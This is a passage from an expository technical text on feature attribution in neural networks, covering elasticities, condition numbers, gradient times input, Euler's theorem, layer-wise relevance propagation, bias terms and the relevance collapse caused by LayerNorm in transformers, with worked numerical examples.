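$$\operatorname{diag}(y)^{-1} J_2 J_1 \operatorname{diag}(x) = \big[\operatorname{diag}(y)^{-1} J_2 \operatorname{diag}(h)\big]\big[\operatorname{diag}(h)^{-1} J_1 \operatorname{diag}(x)\big] = N_2 N_1.$$

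The two copies of $\operatorname{diag}(h)$ cancel. To see this with numbers, calculate the price of the flat in two steps. The first computes $h_1$ = area + 10·rooms = 140 and $h_2$ = rooms = 4, and the second computes price = 50 + 2$h_1$ − 15$h_2$ = 270. The normalised Jacobians multiply to the familiar elasticities:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.037 & -0.222 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.714 & 0.286 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.741 & 0.074 \end{pmatrix}.$$

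Multiplying $h_1$ by 1,000 and dividing its weight in the second step by 1,000 changes the ordinary Jacobian of each step but leaves both normalised matrices the same. This invariance matters inside a network, where the size of a hidden value is often arbitrary.

Biochemists use the same product rule in metabolic control analysis, which groups in Edinburgh and Berlin developed independently around the early 1970s. An elasticity coefficient is the percentage change in the rate of one reaction per one per cent change in the concentration of a substance. A control coefficient is the percentage change in the flow through a pathway per one per cent change in the activity of one enzyme. For a drug that acts on that enzyme, multiplying the two gives the drug's effect on the pathway's flow. If one per cent more of the drug lowers the enzyme's activity by 0.5 per cent, and one per cent less activity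 lowers the flow by 0.2 per cent, one per cent more of the drug lowers the flow by 0.1 per cent.

The product rule fails where a hidden value is zero, because $\operatorname{diag}(h)$ then has no inverse. Suppose the first step computes $h_1$ = area − 25·rooms and $h_2$ = rooms, and the second computes price = 50 + 2$h_1$ + 55$h_2$. The overall model is the same as before, but for this flat $h_1$ is 100 − 100 = 0. The elasticity of $h_1$ with respect to area is infinite and the elasticity of the price with respect to $h_1$ is zero, so their product is undefined. The ordinary Jacobians still multiply correctly, and the elasticity of the price with respect to area is still 0.741.

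Zeros are common in networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Most of these zeros are harmless. In *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference guided by componentwise forward error*, El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) use the absolute elasticity of each activation function $\varphi$ at input $v$, $|v\varphi'(v)/\varphi(v)|$. If the output is zero and stays zero after a small change in $v$, they set the elasticity to zero. A switched-off ReLU then contributes nothing to the product, as in the ordinary Jacobian. If a change makes a zero output non-zero, they set the elasticity to infinity. For a ReLU with a negative input, that takes an error of more than 100 per cent. Setting the elasticity to zero is not an option for hidden units that pass through zero with a non-zero slope.

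### Condition numbers

When a single number has to summarise the whole normalised Jacobian, numerical analysts use the relative condition number, which is the largest ratio of relative change in the output to relative change in the input, for small input changes. Relative changes suit their problem because rounding a number to a floating-point format, the usual way of storing numbers in a computer, changes it by at most a fixed percentage, whatever its size. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks, the limit is about 0.4 per cent.

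Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, set out several versions. The componentwise condition number measures the change in each number as a share of that number. It is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the normalised Jacobian:

$$\kappa_{\text{comp}} = \max_i \sum_j |N_{ij}|.$$

For the flat this is 0.741 + 0.074 = 0.815. If rounding changes the area and the number of rooms by up to 0.4 per cent each, the price changes by at most about 0.33 per cent.

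The normwise condition number measures changes by the length of the whole list of numbers:

$$\kappa_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\lVert J\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

With the ordinary Euclidean length, the flat's sensitivity is $\sqrt{2^2+5^2}\cdot\sqrt{100^2+4^2}/270$, or about 2.00. It changes to 3.06 if area is in hundreds of square metres, and to about 20 if area is in square feet. The number has no unit if all the inputs share one, but here the length $\lVert x\rVert$ combines square metres with rooms. Dividing by the size of the input therefore doesn't by itself make a sensitivity scale-free.

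*Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023) presents the condition number of a network as the relative counterpart of its Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in output to a change in input. It uses a relative measure because models and data can take very large or very small values. Training can reduce the condition number to make the network more robust to small, deliberately harmful input changes.

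Budzinskiy and colleagues' results for RMSNorm show how the componentwise and normwise versions differ. This step, found in many language models, divides a list of numbers by its length and multiplies each result by a learned constant called a gain. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the componentwise condition number is

$$2\left(1 - \frac{\min_i x_i^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right),$$

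which is never more than 2. For the list (3, 4) it is 2(1 − 9/25) = 1.28. The gains do not appear in the formula, because each gain acts like a change of unit for one output. They do appear in the normwise bound. An older step, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean first, so an entry equal to the mean gives an output of zero and the componentwise number is infinite.

El arar and colleagues use componentwise condition numbers to save computation. A network mostly computes weighted sums, some of which are highly sensitive to rounding. In the sum 100 − 99 = 1, for example, the absolute elasticities of the two terms are 100 and 99, so the condition number is 199. Their algorithm first computes a whole layer in low precision, estimates the condition number of each sum and its activation function, and recomputes only the sensitive ones in higher precision. In networks trained on small images of digits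 and clothing, this often gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and computation than using one precision throughout. A normwise condition number combines all the entries of a layer, so it could not have been used to choose which ones to recompute.

### Labatie's normalised sensitivity

A third single number uses the spread of the data instead of the size of the values. Labatie (2019), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, adds a little independent noise of the same variance to every input and compares the ratio of noise to signal before and after the network:

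$$\chi = \sqrt{\frac{\text{noise variance out}}{\text{signal variance out}}}\;\Bigg/\;\sqrt{\frac{\text{noise variance in}}{\text{signal variance in}}}.$$

The signal variance is taken over the dataset, and with several inputs or outputs, each variance is averaged across those inputs or outputs. A network with $\chi$ above 1 amplifies noise relative to the signal, and one with $\chi$ below 1 reduces it. With one input and one output, $\chi$ is the root mean square of the derivative times $\sigma_x/\sigma_y$, so it is closer to the spread-scaled gradient than to the elasticity.

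Labatie studied untrained networks with random weights. In plain networks, the effects of the layers multiply, so as depth increases, either the differences between inputs collapse or the sensitivity grows exponentially. In networks that combine batch normalisation, which standardises hidden values, with connections that skip layers, the sensitivity grows more slowly, following a power law.

For the flat's original dataset with uncorrelated features, $\chi$ is 1.88 with area in square metres and 5.26 with area in hundreds of square metres. The values differ because of the equal noise, since a standard deviation of 0.01 means a hundredth of a square metre in the first case and one square metre in the second. Equal noise makes more sense for pixels or hidden values of similar size.

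| Measure | Area in m² | Area in hundreds of m² | Unchanged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised Jacobian | 0.741, 0.074 | 0.741, 0.074 | any rescaling of any input or output |
| Componentwise condition number | 0.815 | 0.815 | any rescaling of any input or output |
| Normwise condition number | 2.00 | 3.06 | one common factor for all inputs, another for all outputs |
| Labatie's sensitivity | 1.88 | 5.26 | the same common factors, and shifts |

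Budzinskiy and colleagues also define mixed condition numbers, which measure changes componentwise on one side and normwise on the other. Components can be rescaled separately only on the componentwise side.

### Elasticities of a classifier's probabilities

A classifier usually computes a score $z_r$ for each class $r$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_r e^{z_r}}.$$

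Its logarithm is $\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_r e^{z_r}$. Differentiating with respect to $\log x_j$ gives the elasticity of the probability directly:

$$E_{cj} = G_{cj} - \sum_r p_r\, G_{rj}, \qquad G_{rj} = x_j\,\frac{\partial z_r}{\partial x_j}.$$

*ECSEL* (2026) derives the same expression multiplied by $p_c$. This product is the change in the probability itself per proportional change in the feature. Increasing a feature raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's score by more than the probability-weighted average over all classes.

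The elasticity of a score would be a poor substitute for the elasticity of the probability. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities the same but changes the elasticity of each score, because the elasticity divides by the score. The elasticity of the probability doesn't change, because anything added equally to all the scores cancels.

Economists have long used the simplest case, the multinomial logit, in which each option has a score that is linear in its own features. Choice Modelling Academy's *Day 3 Session 3 D Predictions and elasticities* (2025) gives its elasticities. If option $i$ has probability $p_i$ and a feature $x$ with coefficient $\beta$, the elasticity with respect to $x$ is $\beta x(1 - p_i)$ for that option's probability and $-\beta x\, p_i$ for every other option's. Suppose a buyer chooses among several flats, each score falls by 0.01 per thousand euros of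 price, and the flat at 270,000 euros has a probability of 0.4. Its own elasticity is −0.01 × 270 × 0.6 = −1.62, so a price rise of one per cent lowers its probability from 0.400 to about 0.394. The probabilities of the other flats all rise by 1.08 per cent, even if one of them is nearly identical to the flat whose price rose. This is a known restriction of the multinomial logit, and more complex models can avoid it.

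The general formula also applies to neural networks. *A bi-partite generative model framework for analyzing and simulating large scale multiple discrete-continuous travel behaviour data* (2019) computes elasticities with the same backward pass that trains the network, except that the last step takes the derivative with respect to the inputs instead of the weights. *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis* (2018) also computes elasticities from networks and describes them as "standardized derivatives" that allow comparisons across inputs.

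The elasticities of a confident classifier's probabilities need careful interpretation. With two classes, the elasticity of the first probability is $(1 - p_1)$ times the difference $G_{1j} - G_{2j}$. If that difference is 3 and $p_1$ is 0.99, the elasticity is 0.03 for the likely class and −2.97 for the unlikely one. The feature looks unimportant for one class and very important for the other, although the two probabilities change by equal and opposite amounts. The elasticity of the odds, $p_1/p_2$, equals the difference, 3, whatever the probabilities are, so it is often better to report.

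### An engineering example

Inputs with very different units are common in engineering. In *Analysis of the fiber laydown quality in spunbond processes with simulation experiments*, Gramsch, Sarishvili and Schmeißer (2020) studied which settings and material properties affect how fibres land in a process that makes nonwoven fabric for products such as hygiene articles. Jets of air stretch threads of molten polymer and blow them onto a conveyor belt, where they form a web.

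They ran 205 simulations, varying the air speed, the suction pressure under the belt, and the fibre's stiffness, density and weight per length. They trained a small neural network to predict three outputs: the fibre's spread along the belt, its spread across the belt, and a measure of how random the deposition is. Each hidden unit received only one of the five inputs, so the effects of the inputs added up and their derivatives were easy to compute.

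To compare inputs in metres per second, pascals and gigapascals, Gramsch and colleagues used the average elasticity, the mean over all $S$ simulations of the elasticity's absolute value:

$$\mathrm{AE}(x_i) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x^{(s)}\big)\right|\left|\frac{x_i^{(s)}}{y^{(s)}}\right|.$$

| Input | Spread along the belt | Spread across the belt | Randomness |
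|---|---|---|---|
| Air speed | 0.044 | 0.134 | 0.087 |
| Suction pressure | 0.0 | 0.00001 | 0.019 |
| Stiffness | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.056 |
| Density | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Weight per length | 0.136 | 0.061 | 0.203 |

They conclude that weight per length has the largest influence. That holds for two of the three outputs, but for the spread across the belt, the elasticity for air speed is more than twice that for weight per length. They had also concluded from plots of the plain derivatives that air speed matters little compared with the material properties. The elasticities contradict this, since air speed ranks above both stiffness and density for all three outputs.

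The absolute values stop positive and negative elasticities from cancelling, but they also hide the direction of the effect. Making the fibre stiffer increased its spread along the belt at low stiffness and reduced it at high stiffness. The average elasticity of 0.029 does not show this reversal, which Gramsch and colleagues found only in the plots of the derivative. They advise against using the average for an input whose effect changes sign.

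## Gradient times input and when it adds up to the output

Multiplying an elasticity by the output gives gradient times input:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = y\,E_i.$$

For the flat, the products are 200,000 euros for area and 20,000 euros for rooms. They add up to 220,000 euros, but the price is 270,000 euros, so they are not a full breakdown of the price.

Within one prediction, the products and the elasticities give the same ranking of features by size, but across predictions they can disagree. A second flat of 110 square metres with 8 rooms costs 310,000 euros. Its product for area is 220,000 euros, more than the first flat's 200,000, but this is a smaller share of the price, so its elasticity for area is lower, at 0.71 compared with 0.741.

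### From sharper pictures to contributions

The product entered deep learning as a way to get clearer saliency maps. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, reported that multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value improves the maps substantially. They also interpreted the product as an estimate of how much of the output would disappear if the input became zero. The estimate follows the tangent at the current input down to zero, so it is exact for a linear model. Without the term for area, the flat's price falls from 270,000 to 70,000 euros, and the product gives this drop of 200,000 exactly. For $y = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the product is 18 but the true drop is 9.

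A sharper map is only weak evidence of a better explanation, because some of the sharpness can come from the image itself. If black pixels have the value zero, their gradient times input is zero whatever the gradient, so the map inherits the outline of the image. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, tested this with a network that classified handwritten digits. They scaled the pixels from 0 to 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.8. Without noise, gradient times input gave a very crisp map, which they attributed partly to the zeros in the input. The map got worse as the noise increased, while the map of plain gradients stayed fairly stable.

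Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a better reason to multiply by the input. Suppose a model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2.$$

The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment, where it will bring in nearly ten times as much as in the first. If the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the capital will be 115,000 dollars, of which the first investment contributes 105,000 and the second 10,000. Each contribution is the amount invested times the corresponding gradient component. The contributions rank the investments in the opposite order from the gradient, and units don't explain the reversal, since both investments are in dollars.

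Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution because it describes the effect of very small changes around the actual input. They call the product of gradient and input a global attribution because it describes the effect of having the input at all. An investor would use the gradient to decide where to put money and the products to find out where the capital came from.

### Adding up the products for a word

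A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Adding up the gradient-times-input products over the embedding gives the reader a single attribution for the token. The sum also has an invariance that the individual products lack.

Let $x$ be the embedding, and let $x' = Ax$ describe the same embedding in other coordinates, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. The rewritten model is $g(x') = f(A^{-1}x')$, and by the chain rule its gradient is $A^{-\top}\nabla f$. Hence

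$$x'^{\top}\nabla g = x^{\top}A^{\top}A^{-\top}\nabla f = x^{\top}\nabla f.$$

For an embedding with two entries, (3, 1), and a gradient of (2, −1), the products are 6 and −1, and their sum is 5. If we replace the entries with their sum and difference, 4 and 2, the gradient becomes (0.5, 1.5) and the products become 2 and 3, which still sum to 5. The individual products stay the same only if each entry changes only by its own constant factor, as in a change of units.

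This is a reason to prefer the sum to another common score for a word, the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's components, which falls from 3 to 2 in the example when the coordinates change. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) includes both scores in its comparison of attribution methods.

The sum stays the same under a linear change of coordinates because it is the rate at which the output changes as the whole embedding is scaled up proportionally, and doubling the embedding doubles every number in it whichever linear coordinates are used. Whether the products for all the inputs add up to the output also depends on how the output changes when the inputs are scaled up together.

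### Euler's theorem

A function is homogeneous of degree $d$ if multiplying all its inputs by the same positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^d$:

$$f(cx_1, \dots, cx_n) = c^d f(x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to $c$. By the chain rule, the left-hand side gives $\sum_i x_i\,\partial_i f(cx)$, where $\partial_i$ is the partial derivative for input $i$, and the right-hand side gives $d\,c^{d-1}f(x)$. Setting $c = 1$ proves Euler's theorem:

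$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = d\,f(x), \qquad\text{and, if } f(x)\neq 0,\qquad \sum_i E_i = d. \quad\blacksquare$$

The products therefore add up to the output exactly when the degree is 1 or the output is zero. The area of a rectangle, for example, has degree 2 in its length and width. Each elasticity is 1 and each product equals the whole area, so the products add up to twice the area.

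The theorem's converse also holds. If the products sum to $d$ times the output at every input, the function is homogeneous of degree $d$. *Sobolev Independence Criterion* (Mroueh, Sercu and colleagues, 2019) states both directions. A sum rule for elasticities is therefore another way to describe how the output changes when all the inputs grow by the same factor.

In production, economists call this returns to scale. With constant returns, doubling both labour and machinery doubles output, so the elasticities sum to 1. If a bakery makes 1,000 loaves a day and the elasticities are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for ovens, gradient times input is 700 loaves for labour and 300 for ovens. If the bakery pays for every hour of work what the last hour added, and for every oven what the last oven added, the payments total exactly 1,000 loaves. With increasing returns of degree 1.2, the same rule would require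 1,200 loaves.

Demand has degree 0. If a country switches from euros to cents, every price and income becomes a hundred times larger, and a rational buyer still buys the same amount of tea. The elasticities of the demand for tea with respect to all prices and income therefore sum to zero. If they are −1.2 for the price of tea and 0.9 for income, the elasticities for all other prices sum to 0.3.

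In metabolic control analysis, this rule is called the summation theorem. If every enzyme in a pathway becomes $c$ times as active, all the reactions run $c$ times as fast at the same concentrations, so the concentrations can stay the same while the flow through the pathway grows by a factor of $c$. The flow therefore has degree 1 in the enzymes' activities, and its control coefficients sum to 1. One enzyme in the earlier example had a control coefficient of 0.2, so the coefficients of all the others sum to 0.8. The theorem undermined the older idea that a single slowest step must control a pathway, because it allows control to be spread over many enzymes. Each concentration has degree 0, so its control coefficients sum to 0, and if one enzyme raises it, at least one other must lower it.

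The price formula isn't homogeneous of any degree, because its constant term, 50, doesn't scale with the inputs. The elasticities sum to 0.815, and the remaining 0.185 is the constant's share of the price.

### Networks without constants

Many neural networks are homogeneous of degree 1 once their bias terms are removed. A layer of such a network computes weighted sums and applies the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the layer's inputs by a positive $c$ multiplies the weighted sums by $c$ without changing their signs, so the ReLU's outputs are also multiplied by $c$. The same holds for taking the largest of several values, as many image networks do. By Euler's theorem, the products of gradient and input then add up exactly to the output at any input where the network has a gradient.

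A network with two inputs and two hidden units makes this concrete:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2),\qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),\qquad y = 3h_1 + h_2.$$

At the input (2, 1), both hidden units have the value 3, and the output is 12. The gradient is (7, −2), so the products are 14 and −2, which sum to 12.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, is defined without gradients but gives the same numbers. It starts with the output and distributes it backward layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to that unit. In the example, $h_1$ receives 9 of the 12 and $h_2$ receives 3. The value of $h_1$ is 4 − 1, so $x_1$ gets 4/3 of the 9, or 12, and $x_2$ gets −1/3 of it, or −3. The value of $h_2$ is 2 + 1, so $x_1$ gets 2 of its 3 and $x_2$ gets 1. The totals are 14 for $x_1$ and −2 for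 $x_2$.

Shrikumar and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues proved in 2016 that this always happens in ReLU networks. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$, and $h_j$ is the value of an active unit, the basic rule of LRP is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{h_j}\,R_j.$$

At the output, the relevance $R$ equals the output itself. Suppose that in some layer $R_j$ equals $h_j$ times the derivative of the output with respect to $h_j$. Then $h_j$ cancels, and the relevance of $x_i$ is $x_i$ times the sum over $j$ of $w_{ij}\,\partial y/\partial h_j$, which equals $x_i\,\partial y/\partial x_i$. The same relation therefore holds in each earlier layer, down to the inputs. The proof also covers networks with constant terms, provided $h_j$ includes them.

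Dividing by $h_j$ is unstable when $h_j$ is close to zero, so users of LRP often add a small number to the denominator. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that, because of the cancellation, gradient times input gives the exact result without this division. Other LRP rules deliberately differ from gradient times input, for example by amplifying positive contributions. Sarpong and Commey note that some of these rules can give credit to an input that has no effect on the model. Gradient times input gives such an input no credit, because the derivative is zero.

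The agreement also depends on the ReLU. Ancona and colleagues showed that, for other activation functions, the basic rule replaces the function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. At an input of 0.01, the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, has a slope of about 0.25, but its output is about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50. In their experiments, LRP with this rule concentrated the attributions on a few features and failed to produce meaningful maps for sigmoid networks.

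In a ReLU network without bias terms, DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) and integrated gradients also give the same values as gradient times input if their reference point is zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from the reference point to the input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) extends the result for integrated gradients to networks that are homogeneous of any degree $d \geq 1$. The gradient at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha^{d-1}$ times the gradient at $x$, and the average of $\alpha^{d-1}$ between 0 and 1 is $1/d$. Integrated gradients from zero therefore equal the products of gradient and input divided by $d$, so they add up to the output for any such $d$.

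Even when the products add up exactly to the output, a single product can differ from the effect of removing its input. In the small network, the product for $x_1$ is 14, but replacing $x_1$ with zero lowers the output by 11, from 12 to 1. The unit $h_1$ switches off as $x_1$ falls to zero, and the gradient at (2, 1) does not reflect that change. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared can predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs, unless the model is linear.

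### Bias terms

Most networks add constants, called biases, to their weighted sums, just as the price formula adds 50. A deep network has one for nearly every unit. We can make the attributions add up to the output again by either giving the biases a share of it or building the network without biases.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, took the first way. If all the inputs and all the biases of a ReLU network grow by the same factor, so does the output. The network therefore has degree 1 in the inputs $x$ and the biases $b$ together, and Euler's theorem gives

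$$f(x; b) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}.$$

For the flat, this is 220 + 50 = 270. Their example is the function $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - x)$ with $a = b = 1$. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, but the ReLU is off and the gradient is zero, so the input gets 0. The bias $a$ gets 1 and the bias $b$ gets 0.

They also proved that a saliency map with one number per input can't both stay the same wherever the network behaves like one linear function, as the gradient does, and contain enough information to recover the output from the input. A linear function of $n$ inputs has $n + 1$ coefficients, so $n$ numbers aren't enough to specify it. If the price formula began with 80 instead of 50, for example, the gradient would still be (2, 5).

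The biases can make up a large part of the total. Batch normalisation subtracts a running average from each hidden value, which acts as a further bias, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Attributing much of a prediction to constants inside the network is correct, but it doesn't show which pixels mattered. Many biases in an image network act at a particular place in the image, so Srinivas and Fleuret draw the biases' shares as maps and add them to the map for the inputs. They first take absolute values and rescale each map to the range from 0 to 1, so the values in the combined map no longer add up to the output. The combined map still did well in their tests, which removed pixels and measured the effect.

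How much credit the constants get also depends on where each input's zero is set, because moving the zero shifts credit between the input and a bias.

Hesse and colleagues instead trained networks without biases. They compared three well-known image classifiers with their bias-free versions on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Accuracy is the share of test images whose correct category is among the network's five highest-scoring categories. The gap is the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

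| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Gap with biases | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The two methods disagree almost completely when the networks have biases, but agree without them, apart from small numerical errors in the integrated gradients. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy from leaving out the biases marginal, which is fair for AlexNet and VGG16. For ResNet-50, the most accurate of the three, the error rate rises by about a fifth, from 7.44 to 8.88 per cent.

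They also checked whether the products pick out the right pixels in the bias-free AlexNet. In one test, they blurred the pixels with the lowest attributions first and recorded the score of the correct category, which should stay high. The average score was 7.38 for gradient times input, 3.87 for the plain gradient and 3.81 for a random order. In another test, they blurred the pixels with the largest absolute attributions first and recorded accuracy. Here the plain gradient did slightly better than the product.

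Because a network without biases is homogeneous of degree one, dimming an image by multiplying all its pixels by 0.3 multiplies every category's score by 0.3, so the order of the categories stays the same. As contrast decreased, the accuracy of the bias-free AlexNet did not drop, while that of the ordinary one fell sharply. However, a network without biases must output zero for an image of zeros, even if a different output would fit the data better.

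### Layer normalisation

Language models have a more serious problem than biases. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of hidden values and divides by their standard deviation:

$$u_i = \frac{x_i - m}{\sqrt{\epsilon + v}}.$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the list, $v$ is its variance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without $\epsilon$, doubling the whole list would not change the output, because the standard deviation would double too. The step would have degree 0, so the products at its input would sum to zero.

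To find the exact loss, multiply the list by $c$. The mean grows by $c$ and the variance by $c^2$, so

$$u_i(c) = \frac{c\,(x_i - m)}{\sqrt{\epsilon + c^2 v}}, \qquad \frac{du_i}{dc}\bigg|_{c=1} = u_i\left(1 - \frac{v}{\epsilon + v}\right) = u_i\,\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + v}.$$

The sum of the products at the input is the rate at which the output $f$ changes with $c$. By the chain rule,

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + v}\,\sum_i u_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}. \quad\blacksquare$$

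Only the fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + v)$ of the total gets through the normalisation. With a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.00001 and a variance $v$ of 1, that is about a hundred-thousandth. Ali, Schnake and colleagues proved this in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) and call the effect relevance collapse. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, connections that skip layers carry part of the total around the normalisation, so the products at the inputs needn't sum to zero. Their sum still has no fixed relation to the output. In a transformer that Ali and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, the sums tended to be low when the output was high.

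RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean, also has degree 0 apart from its small constant. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that nearly all the open-source language models it analysed apply RMSNorm to the input of every attention and feed-forward step. The outputs of those steps therefore do not depend on the overall size of the values they receive.

Attention adds a smaller error. An attention step replaces each token's list with a weighted average of several tokens' lists, using weights that come from scores that multiply one token by another. When all the lists grow by $c$, the scores grow by $c^2$ and the weights shift towards the tokens with high scores. The average would have degree 1 if the weights stayed constant, but because they shift, the total at the input includes an extra term equal to twice the covariance between the scores and the tokens' values.

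Ali and colleagues treat the divisor in LayerNorm and the weights in attention as constants while computing the gradient. Both steps are then linear, with degree 1, so they preserve the total of gradient times input. The forward calculation and the prediction don't change, and implementing this only requires marking a few quantities as constant. For the list (1, 2, 6), with the third normalised value as the output and $\epsilon$ left out, the two calculations compare as follows.

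| Entry | Value | Normalised value | Product, ordinary gradient | Product, constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −0.926 | 0.044 | −0.154 |
| Second | 2 | −0.463 | −0.110 | −0.309 |
| Third | 6 | 1.389 | 0.066 | 1.852 |
| Sum | | | 0.000 | 1.389 |

The ordinary products rank the second entry first. With a constant divisor, the third entry dominates and the products sum to the output.

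The corrected gradient no longer measures the model's sensitivity. Raising the third entry from 6 to 7 raises its normalised value by only 0.008, from 1.389 to 1.397, because the divisor grows too. The ordinary gradient of 0.011 predicts this well, while the corrected gradient of 0.309 is far too large. But replacing the third entry with zero lowers its normalised value by 2.61, and the corrected product of 1.85 is much closer to that than the ordinary product of 0.07. As with the two investments, the ordinary gradient is better for estimating the effect of a small change, and the corrected product is better for estimating what the entry contributed.

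Ali and colleagues tested their remedy on nine tasks. For text, they began with a sentence made up entirely of unknown words and restored the real words in order of attribution, highest first. A good attribution soon raises the probability of the correct class, so its average over the whole procedure is high. These are the averages for two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and for the recognition of emotions in tweets:

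| Order of words | SST-2 | IMDB | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| LayerNorm divisor constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

The combination beat ordinary gradient times input on all nine tasks, and most of the gain came from the LayerNorm correction. Holding only the attention weights fixed made the result slightly worse on IMDB. The sums of the corrected products closely matched the outputs, and Ali and colleagues attribute the small deviations to biases.

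### Attribution in language models since 2025

Holding the divisor constant has become common practice. Arras and colleagues applied it to the language models BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, and showed that two forms of LRP for transformers are gradient times input with a modified gradient. They point out that the attributions add up exactly to the model's score only if all biases are zero, and suggest setting the biases to zero to test the software.

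One form holds the attention weights constant, as Ali and colleagues do, while the other, AttnLRP, also gives credit to the tokens that determined the weights. The products of two quantities in attention have degree 2, so gradient times input would count each product twice. AttnLRP instead gives each factor half the credit, which is the division by $d$ in Euler's theorem. At the softmax that turns scores into weights, it uses ordinary gradient times input, even though this changes the total.

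Other methods now use these rules as components. *CRANE* (2026) scores neurons in multilingual language models with them to find those that matter for a particular language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens in models that process both images and text. For transformers that classify images, *Playing the network backward* (2026) computes LayerNorm's mean and divisor from a copy of the values that is excluded from the gradient, so the mean is constant as well as the divisor.

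*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives a different reason for holding the divisor constant. In a transformer, the input to LayerNorm is a sum of the outputs of many earlier components. Removing one of them usually makes the divisor smaller, which amplifies all the others and partly offsets the removal. The ordinary gradient includes this compensation and therefore understates what the component did. This argument is sound for measuring the component's direct contribution, but predicting the output after the component is removed requires including the compensation.

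Researchers can test the corrected gradients against actual interventions. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) does this with sentences in which one person gives an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. Activation patching replaces one component's output with its output for a second sentence, here the same one with the two names swapped, and reruns the rest of the model. This is accurate but requires a separate run for every component. A faster estimate multiplies the difference between the two outputs by the gradient. Over 100 pairs of sentences, the correlation between this estimate and the effects measured by patching, for the feed-forward steps of GPT-2 Large, was 0.006 with the ordinary gradient and 0.956 with LRP's modified gradient.

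Such a large improvement is strong evidence that ordinary gradients can be useless for predicting large changes deep inside a language model. The result doesn't show how much of this improvement comes from normalisation, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also changed the rules for attention and the activation functions. They found improvements in eight models from four families, with the largest for the feed-forward steps and the running total passed from layer to layer.

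The correction is suitable for explaining a trained network but not for training one. A function of degree 0 has a gradient at right angles to its input, because the products of gradient and input sum to zero. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) shows that holding the divisor constant removes this property, and cites earlier reports that this makes training worse. The inventors of batch normalisation had already described an extreme case in 2015, in which the training step ignores the normalisation and a parameter can grow without limit while the loss stays the same.

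## Differences from a reference point

Gradient times input credits the flat's area with 200,000 euros, the amount the price would fall if the flat had no floor area at all. No buyer has that alternative. Someone choosing between this flat and the one with 90 square metres and 4 rooms wants to know why this one costs 20,000 euros more. The simplest answer multiplies each partial derivative by the difference between the two flats:

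$$(x_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

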